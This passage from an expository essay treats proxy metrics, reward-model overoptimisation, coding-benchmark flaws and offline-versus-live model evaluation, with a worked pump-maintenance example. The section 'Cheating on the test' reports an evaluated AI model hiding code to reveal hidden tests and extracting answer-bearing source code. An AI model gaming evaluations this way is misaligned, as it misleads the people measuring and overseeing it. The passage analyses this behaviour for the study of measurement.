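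Actual Balance assumes much of its conclusion, since it stipulates that running down an omitted attribute would leave things worse than they are now. This makes it less impressive as a theorem but easier to use, because a manager can ask whether the plant would be worse off with worn-out machines and maximum output than it is today. Neither Neth's conditions nor the original theorem indicates how soon the loss would come. The model also leaves out uncertainty and events unrelated to the optimisation.

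Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to require the system to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. The other is to update the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever matters most at the time, and to limit how much the system can change things between updates. They prove that combining the two reaches the best state. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and how much each one matters, and that people usually need a proxy because they can't do that. A weaker remedy is to stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse. The plant could check for this by inspecting a random sample of machines every quarter, although wear from skipped maintenance may take longer than that to appear.

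A proxy can also fail by rewarding something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that has to pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward $M$, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy also gives a reward of $M/20$ for each step in the intermediate state, staying there forever earns a higher average reward than reaching the goal. Similarly, if a plant gave crews a little credit for every hour spent preparing a repair, they could spend most of their time preparing and complete few repairs.

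### Reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how performance on the true objective changes as this optimisation continues.

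Collecting enough human judgements to measure the effect was too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90% of these labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model itself to write answers that the proxy scores highly.

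They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The gold reward fitted these two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

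where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. In both cases the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward for best-of-$n$ peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 answers would raise $d$ to 3 and reduce the gold reward to 0.75.

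Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it with an experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact. Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold rewards. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but had about the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

Normally distributed noise alone can't explain the fall in gold reward, because the winner's true value would then keep rising with its score, as in the table of candidates above. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra text has stopped helping.

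Fresh labels should reduce the problem. If developers retrain the reward model $k$ times and each round covers a distance of $d/k$, the formula for reinforcement learning gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k.$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

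The experiment also leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want, because the gold model is correct by definition. Neth cites later research on remedies, in which Karwowski and colleagues (2024) suggest stopping early and Coste and colleagues (2023) found that using several reward models together helps. Neth points out that several reward models can still miss the same thing. Gao and colleagues tried to restrain the optimisation by penalising the divergence, but this worked no better than stopping early.

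"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes experiments in which adversarial Goodhart, where a model manipulates the proxy, was not expected because the models were not capable enough. The paper warns that its formulas might break down for models that are. Since then, some models have manipulated the proxy in coding tests.

### Passing tests and useful software

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives the project's code and a description of a bug or requested feature, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch passes if it satisfies hidden tests. Passing these tests is a proxy for writing software that the project could use.

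OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after experts had screened 1,699 problems for unfair tests. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision and describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function named `get_annotation` that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out.

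The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the problems that were hardest for its model. But the audit found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated 5–10%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If no model could solve the 82 flawed problems fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, leaving little room for better models to score higher.

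Some models solved problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, worth about six percentage points of its score, and its written reasoning on one included details from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three reproduced parts of problem descriptions or official solutions, in some cases word for word. This large-scale data leakage occurs because the benchmark and its solutions are public and developers train models on public code. Leakage raises scores and the overly strict tests lower them, but nobody has measured the net effect.

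OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. By then, the best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 problems for closer review. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgement, and 200 were classified as broken. A review by five engineers per problem classified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public problems are broken overall.

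If that estimate is right, a model could earn at most 70 points from the sound problems, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points came from broken ones. A model can pass a broken problem because the tests are too lenient, which the engineers considered the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark. It can also guess an unstated requirement or remember it from training. Passing in any of these ways is not good evidence that the model writes better software.

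Even sound tests cover only part of what a project needs. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four project maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, did not know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. To adjust for this, METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68.

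After this adjustment, the approval rate was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer normally revises a patch after feedback, so the gap doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 problems and found one exception. However, OpenAI's audit suggests that exceptions may be more common among the hardest problems, which would make the true gap somewhat smaller.

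### Cheating on the test

METR also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate depended mostly on how METR counted cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

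| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success is clearly wrong if the aim is to measure useful work. Counting it as failure may be too strict, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data from several of the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring a capable model.

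This is the kind of adversarial Goodhart that Gao and colleagues expected from more capable models. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it notes that prompt and task wording can affect the rate.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was easy to see, and said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less bad behaviour. The rate of detected cheating is itself a proxy for how much models cheat. If developers train models until that rate falls to zero, they can't tell from the rate alone whether the models cheat less or hide it better.

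### Whether the scores still track progress

Defenders of benchmarks can argue that inexact scores are still useful because better models tend to score higher. METR's review of patches partly tests this claim. The table compares successive Anthropic models on the same 95 problems.

| Models compared | Problems passed | Main change in the maintainers' reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 → 51 | Many more acceptable patches, but also more that passed the tests without working properly |
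| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → Claude Opus 4 | 51 → 60 | Hardly any more acceptable patches |
| Claude Opus 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 → 63 | Better code quality |

Test scores and maintainers' approval both rose over the whole period, so the reply is right about broad progress but wrong about individual steps. The second step added nine passes but almost no acceptable patches, and the third added only three passes while the code improved. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 61 problems, between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but maintainers found its code quality substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. A team choosing between these models by test score would be relying on a difference of one or two problems.

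It is less certain whether the scores overstate the speed of progress. Approval rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The review also ended with models from late 2025, so it does not cover the later months in which scores on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points.

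METR relied on the same argument when its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. It used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research tasks. The conclusion may well be correct, since several imperfect measures that agree are better evidence than one. But their agreement is weaker evidence if the other scores have the same faults, such as memorised solutions or undetected cheating. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says that this did not change its conclusions.

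## Offline gains tested in live systems

A randomised live test directly measures a model's value in deployment. In an A/B test, the owner of a website randomly assigns visitors to the old model or the new one and compares what the two groups do. Because assignment is random, any difference too large to be luck comes from the change of model. Most of the evidence on whether offline gains carry over to deployment comes from websites, because they can run such tests cheaply.

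### Twenty-three comparisons at Booking.com

Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), in *150 successful machine learning models*, describe what the travel site Booking.com learned from about 150 models. They compared 23 pairs of models, each with a new candidate and a model that had already proved its value in a randomised trial. The offline gain was the relative difference in AUROC for classifiers, or in mean reciprocal rank for models that order a list. (Reciprocal rank is 1 if the right item comes first, 1/2 if second, and so on.) The live gain was the relative difference in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who book.

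The correlation between offline and live gains was −0.1 across 23 pairs, according to Data Science Central's *Surprise*. The standard formula gives a 90% confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.26, which rules out a strong positive correlation but not a weak one. Noise in the trials may also have lowered the measured correlation. If half the variation in the measured live gains were chance, a true correlation of 0.35 would be measured as about 0.25, inside the interval. The pairs also cover many kinds of model, and the correlation within a single product could be stronger.

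Bernardi and colleagues offer several explanations. A product may have no more value to gain from a better model. Or the old and new models may agree about most visitors, so the change affects few people. Motohashi's (2019) slides on the paper, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, give an example. The old model is right 80% of the time, and the new one corrects half of its errors but makes new ones in another 5% of cases. The two models then differ on only 15% of visitors, and the new model is wrong about a third of those.

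Booking.com compares models only on visitors for whom the models' outputs differ. In Motohashi's example, this needs about 15% as much traffic as comparing them on all visitors, because the other 85% would add noise but no effect.

Another explanation is that the model over-optimizes a proxy, such as clicks. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was looking at. Visitors clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but fewer people booked because they had so many near-identical options. Accurate predictions can also unsettle people, an effect the researchers call the uncanny valley and illustrate with a model that recommends destinations. All of these explanations are plausible, but the correlation isn't enough to determine how much each one matters.

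Speed also affects conversion. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its service, a latency increase of about 30% reduced conversion by about 0.5%. A more accurate model can therefore lose bookings if it takes longer to respond, and AUROC does not measure response time.

### Missing features and mismatched versions at Pinterest

Offline gains can also disappear in a live test because the live system isn't running the model that the engineers tested. In February 2026, Pinterest Engineering's *Bridging the Gap* described this problem in models that predict conversions, meaning purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants. New versions cut a measure of prediction error by 20–45% offline. But for important groups of campaigns, advertisers' cost per action stayed the same or got slightly worse, according to a summary of the post in sysdesign-wiki's *Online-offline discrepancy*.

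The team sorted the possible causes into three layers, beginning with whether the offline metrics were trustworthy, since a biased sample or a leaked label could have produced a false gain. According to daily.dev's *Bridging the Gap*, an outline of the post, the team quickly ruled out faults in the offline evaluation, differences in exposure and traffic share, and timeouts or failed requests. The two remaining causes both concern how the system computes a score.

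The model has two parts, called towers. One turns information about the person and the context into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for each advertisement, or Pin. The score depends on how well the two embeddings match. Pinterest computes and stores the Pin embeddings ahead of time, so the live system only has to look them up.

Some inputs never reached the system that computes these embeddings. sysdesign-wiki names three families of them: flags for an advertiser's targeting settings, counts of off-site conversion visits over the past 1, 7, 30 and 90 days, and annotations and image embeddings. The fault then developed in three steps:

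1. The training logs contained these inputs, so the model learned to rely on them.
2. The offline test read the same kind of logs, so the inputs were present and the error fell.
3. The live system lacked the inputs, so the model had to score advertisements without them.

Missing inputs can reorder the advertisements as well as lower their scores. Suppose the model gives advertisement A a 5% chance of a conversion, and recent visits contribute 1.5 to the log-odds. Without the visit counts, the odds fall by a factor of $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ and the prediction drops to about 1.2%. Advertisement B has had no visits, so its prediction stays at 2%. A therefore ranks above B offline but below it in the live system.

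The other cause was a version mismatch between the two towers. Pinterest writes Pin embeddings into hourly snapshots but updates the query tower separately, so a new query tower can read embeddings from an older Pin tower. Retraining can change what each number in an embedding represents. In the made-up example below, the score is the dot product of the two embeddings, and retraining has swapped what the two positions represent.

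| | Query | Ad A | Ad B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both towers old | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 5 | 7 |
| Both towers new | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | 5 | 7 |
| New query tower, old ad tower | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 7 | 5 |

Each version ranks B first, but the mixture ranks A first. An offline test that always pairs matching versions would never reveal this.

Both faults break the condition that the live system runs the same model on the same inputs. Pinterest's A/B results are therefore weak evidence against the offline metric, because visitors never received the predictions it had scored. In *How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models*, Song, Miao and Kumar (2024) report a similar gap in several recent versions of the ad-ranking models at DoorDash, a delivery company, and describe the problem as common in the industry.

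### Offline scores that picked the live winner

Offline scores can also predict live results very well. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 114 pairs of models that rank products in Amazon's search results. They tested the models live by interleaving, which merges two models' rankings into one list shown to the same shopper and needs much less traffic than an A/B test. They counted the model whose products sold more units as the better one.

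Most of their offline metrics were forms of normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which is higher when relevant products are ranked near the top. A product in position $j$ contributes its relevance divided by $\log_2(1+j)$, so a purchased product adds 1 in first place and 0.5 in third. Dividing the total by the total for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1. The researchers computed these scores on about two million real searches, replayed shortly after shoppers made them.

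| What counts as relevant (top 10 products) | Live winner picked, all 114 pairs | Live winner picked, 101 pairs with a significant live difference |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the shopper bought the product | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| How many units the shopper bought | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| Estimated probability of purchase | 72.8% | 77.2% |

The metrics based on actual purchases probably did so well because they measure nearly the same thing as the live metric. Estimated purchase probability is a more elaborate label that corrects for the position in which shoppers saw each product, but metrics based on it ranked the wrong model higher much more often. They were still slightly better at detecting statistically significant differences between models. A metric can therefore detect differences reliably and still rank the models in the wrong order.

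Wang and colleagues measured which model won but not by how much, and close contests were harder to predict. The percentages imply that the purchase metric was right on 98 of the 101 pairs with a clear winner but on only 9 of the other 13. Thirteen pairs are too few for a firm estimate, but an engineer choosing between two good models usually faces a close contest.

Airbnb's search engine is another frequently cited success. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) shows gains in both NDCG and bookings over a series of models that Airbnb launched, so it probably leaves out candidates that scored well offline and failed live. The first neural network to go live did not change bookings compared with the decision trees it replaced. Eppo's *machine learning teams are ab experimentation teams* claims that Airbnb's ranking team found only a loose correlation between offline and live results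 across 20 model versions, most of which looked good offline and had no effect in production. Eppo sells software for running experiments, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

Airbnb learned how large an offline gain has to be before a live test is worthwhile. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) treats an NDCG gain of 0.3% as a promising sign of a significant increase in bookings. Adding 50% more parameters to the existing model raised NDCG by only 0.05–0.1%. A threshold like this is useful for choosing which changes to test live, though it can't replace those tests.

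Offline gains can be a weaker guide to live results when a system uses several models at once. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) gave each of its models at least 5% of live traffic and compared NDCG, an offline ranking metric, with the change in revenue. At the stage that first selects candidate advertisements, NDCG explained 31.5% of the variation in revenue gains ($R^2$ = 0.315). The correlation was generally higher at the next stage. The paper suggests that a model's offline gains show up in revenue only if the model supplies a dominant share of the candidates. The effect would be similar at a plant where the pump model was only one of several reasons for ordering a repair.

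### A coding assistant

In live tests of coding tools, the live metric may itself be a proxy. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Its developers at Microsoft scored candidates offline on recorded editing sessions, using an AI judge to grade suggestions that did not match a human-labelled answer. They also ran full A/B tests on twenty candidates. After they adjusted for the number of comparisons, no association between an offline and a live metric met the paper's significance threshold.

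With only 20 candidates, this is weak evidence that the offline scores were useless. Even without the adjustment, a correlation would need to be at least 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level.

The final version cut dismissed suggestions per user by 10.1%, but this result was not significant after adjustment either. The estimated change in the amount of suggested code that programmers accepted and kept was slightly negative and also not significant. Fewer dismissals probably mean fewer interruptions, but they are not evidence that programmers get more done.

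The largest drop in dismissals, 22.4%, came when the developers kept the model fixed and stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again. An offline score for the model alone would have been the same before and after this change.

### Estimating a live result from old records

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate from past records what a different decision rule would have achieved. The best-known method is inverse propensity weighting. Let $\pi_0(d \mid x)$ be the probability that the crew's past policy chose action $d$ for a pump with readings $x$, and let $u_i$ be the payoff in record $i$. The estimated value of a new policy $\pi$ is

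$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_i) = d_i]}{\pi_0(d_i \mid x_i)}\,u_i,$$

where the numerator is 1 if the new policy would have taken the recorded action and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a normal week of running is worth 10 units, a week with a service 6, and a week with a breakdown −40.

| Pump | What the crew did | Probability of that action | Payoff | What the new policy would do | Contribution |
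|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Serviced it | 0.50 | 6 | Service it | 6 / 0.50 = 12 |
| 17 | Left it | 0.80 | 10 | Leave it | 10 / 0.80 = 12.5 |
| 28 | Left it | 0.75 | −40 | Service it | 0 |

The estimate for the new policy is (12 + 12.5 + 0) / 3, or about 8.2 units a week, compared with the crew's actual average of −8. Pump 3 counts double because the crew serviced pumps like it only half the time, so it also represents a similar pump that the crew left alone. Pump 28 contributes nothing because its record doesn't show what would have happened after a service. A longer log would include similar pumps that the crew did service, and their results would supply the missing information.

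The weights work because they cancel the crew's preferences. Among pumps with readings $x$, the share of records with the new policy's action is $\pi_0(\pi(x) \mid x)$, and each of those records has a weight of one over that share. The expected contribution is therefore

$$\pi_0(\pi(x)\mid x)\cdot\frac{1}{\pi_0(\pi(x)\mid x)}\cdot \mathbb{E}[\,u(\pi(x), Y(\pi(x)))\mid x\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,u(\pi(x), Y(\pi(x)))\mid x\,],$$

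and averaging over all pumps gives $V(\pi)$. This requires correct probabilities and no hidden confounders.

Rare actions make the estimate unstable. If the crew took an action with a probability of 1%, each matching record has a weight of 100. One breakdown among those records then contributes −4,000 units, which lowers the average over a 1,000-record log by 4 units a week.

The method suits online services because they can choose some of what they show at random and record the probabilities. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes tests on news recommendation in which this kind of evaluation gave unbiased estimates of the total payoff. In *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist* (2019), Gruson, Chandar and colleagues corrected the bias in their records of music recommendations and found that offline results correlated well with A/B test results.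 They note that much earlier work had found the opposite.

### Maintenance records without random choices

A maintenance crew usually follows fixed rules. Suppose it services only pumps that vibrate at more than 5 mm/s, and a new model recommends servicing pumps from 3 mm/s. The crew never serviced pumps between 3 and 5 mm/s, so there are no records of what servicing them achieves. The formula divides by the crew's probability of servicing a pump, which is zero for exactly the pumps on which the two policies differ.

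Software may not report an error, because the log contains no record with that action. If a fifth of the pump-weeks fall in this range, those records get a weight of zero and the rest get a weight of one. An average weight of 0.8, when it should be close to 1, is a useful warning sign. Dividing by the total weight instead of by $n$ would hide the problem. The result would be the average payoff for pumps that both policies treat the same way, which can't show whether the new policy is better.

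Technicians sometimes depart from the rules, and an engineer could use the log to estimate how often. But a technician may have serviced a pump at 4 mm/s because it was grinding, and the noise is a hidden confounder if the log doesn't mention it. Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi (2018), in *Learning to Match*, discuss propensity weighting for a related bias in Booking.com's data and warn that its strong guarantees need "very strong assumptions". The engineer could instead predict the missing outcomes with a second model, but between 3 and 5 mm/s that model would be extrapolating from pumps outside the range.

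The plant can fix this for future records by randomizing some of its servicing. For example, it could service a randomly chosen tenth of the pumps between 3 and 5 mm/s and record the probability each time. A matching record would then have a manageable weight of 10, and the plant would learn whether early servicing helps before adopting the new rule everywhere.

### A staged trial for the pump fleet

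A plant with forty pumps can test a model in four stages, starting with the cheapest. The plant can reject a bad model in the early stages, but it needs random assignment to show that a model reduces breakdowns.

To replay the model on later data, the engineer fixes the model, the cutoff and the crew's response in advance, then feeds in readings from later months in the order they arrived. Each prediction may use only data that existed at that moment. The engineer counts the failures caught, the false alarms and the inspections per week, and compares the total cost with that of a simple rule such as a vibration limit. If the model can't beat the simple rule in the replay, the trial should stop.

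The model now runs silently on the live system, so the crew doesn't see its output. For every prediction, the system stores the inputs, the result and the version of each component. A week later, the engineer recomputes the same predictions from the plant's database. Any difference reveals a fault like Pinterest's, such as a sensor whose readings reach the database but not the live model.

The engineer can also check the model before any pump has failed. Booking.com often has to wait weeks or months to learn whether a prediction was right, so its engineers look at the distribution of a classifier's scores. Two smooth, well-separated peaks suggest that the model is distinguishing two classes, though they don't prove that it is good. Other shapes can indicate a defect.

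Running the model silently also makes its alarms easier to check, because the crew doesn't see them and so can't act on them to prevent the failures that would confirm them. The engineer can also see how many alarms concern pumps the crew already planned to repair. The plant still needs to show the crew any alarm that suggests danger to people.

The plant shows the crew alarms for a randomly chosen set of machines. Randomizing by individual pump gives the most information for a fixed number of machines, but the two groups can affect each other. If the crew spends its week on flagged pumps, it has less time for the rest, and the model looks better than it is. If technicians learn from the alarms which noises matter, they catch more faults in both groups, and the model looks worse than it is.

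Assigning whole sites avoids most of this, but pumps at the same site share a crew, a climate and a supplier, so each additional pump adds less information. With $m$ pumps per site and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, the trial needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many pumps as it would if their outcomes were independent. For sites of forty pumps and a correlation of 0.05, that is 2.95 times as many. A company that intends to install the model everywhere can still choose at random which sites get it first.

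After deployment, a crew that trusts the model may stop inspecting pumps without an alarm, and faults there can go unrecorded until something breaks. The plant should therefore inspect a random sample of unflagged pumps. The inspector shouldn't know which pumps the model has flagged, because people look harder where they expect to find a fault.

If $n$ random inspections find no faults, the true share of faulty pumps is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. One inspection a week gives an upper limit of about 6% after a year. Weekly inspections are enough to notice that the model is missing a common type of fault, but not to measure a miss rate of a fraction of a percent.

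### How many machine-years a trial needs

Rare failures make the random assignment stage slow. Let $\lambda_0$ be the yearly number of failures per machine without the model and $\lambda_1$ the number with it. If failures occur independently, each group needs about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\lambda_0 + \lambda_1)}{(\lambda_0 - \lambda_1)^2}$$

machine-years. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The table gives totals for both groups. Its first row uses the failure rate from the earlier example, in which 330 of 10,000 machine-weeks ended in a failure.

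| Failures per machine per year | Machine-years to detect a 50% reduction | Time with forty pumps | Machine-years to detect a 30% reduction | Time with forty pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 55 | 1.4 years | 174 | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 188 | 4.7 years | 592 | 15 years |
| 0.1 | 941 | 24 years | 2,962 | 74 years |

A trial needs about 70 failures to detect a 50% reduction and about 250 to detect a 30% reduction, whatever the failure rate. A single plant with reliable pumps would take too long to record that many. Ten such plants together could collect 941 machine-years in about two and a half years if they assigned pumps individually, but would need nearly three times as long if they assigned whole sites.

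A plant can shorten the trial by comparing only the cases that the model affects, as Booking.com does. The model scores every pump, but the crew sees only a random half of the alarms. The engineer then compares pumps whose alarms the crew saw with pumps whose alarms stayed hidden. The cautious model from the earlier example raised 246 alarms in 10,000 machine-weeks, and 198 of them were correct. If servicing prevents half of the failures, the failure rate after an alarm falls from about 80% to 40%, and about 40 alarms are enough to detect the difference. Collecting them would take about 31 machine-years, compared with 174 for a comparison of all machines.

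In the shorter trial, about 16 of the 20 hidden alarms would be followed by a breakdown that the plant could have tried to prevent. Hiding alarms is acceptable only where a standby pump can take over and a breakdown endangers nobody. Elsewhere, the plant could limit the coin toss to alarms near the cutoff, where the benefit of a service is least certain.

### Field trials of predictive maintenance

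Few published studies seem to have randomly assigned machines or sites to predictive maintenance and then counted breakdowns or costs. The cost studies described earlier used stored records or simulated failures. Randomized trials are probably rare partly because they require so many machine-years, as the table shows. Companies also have little incentive to publish a trial in which an expensive system made no difference.

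Reports of savings more often compare a plant before and after it installed a model, which can mislead even when every number is correct. Suppose a site averages eight breakdowns a year, has twelve in a bad year, and buys a predictive system in response. The next year it will probably have about eight again even if the system does nothing, and the system will appear to have prevented a third of the breakdowns. A company that installs the system at half of its worst sites, chosen at random, can measure how much the other half improve without it.
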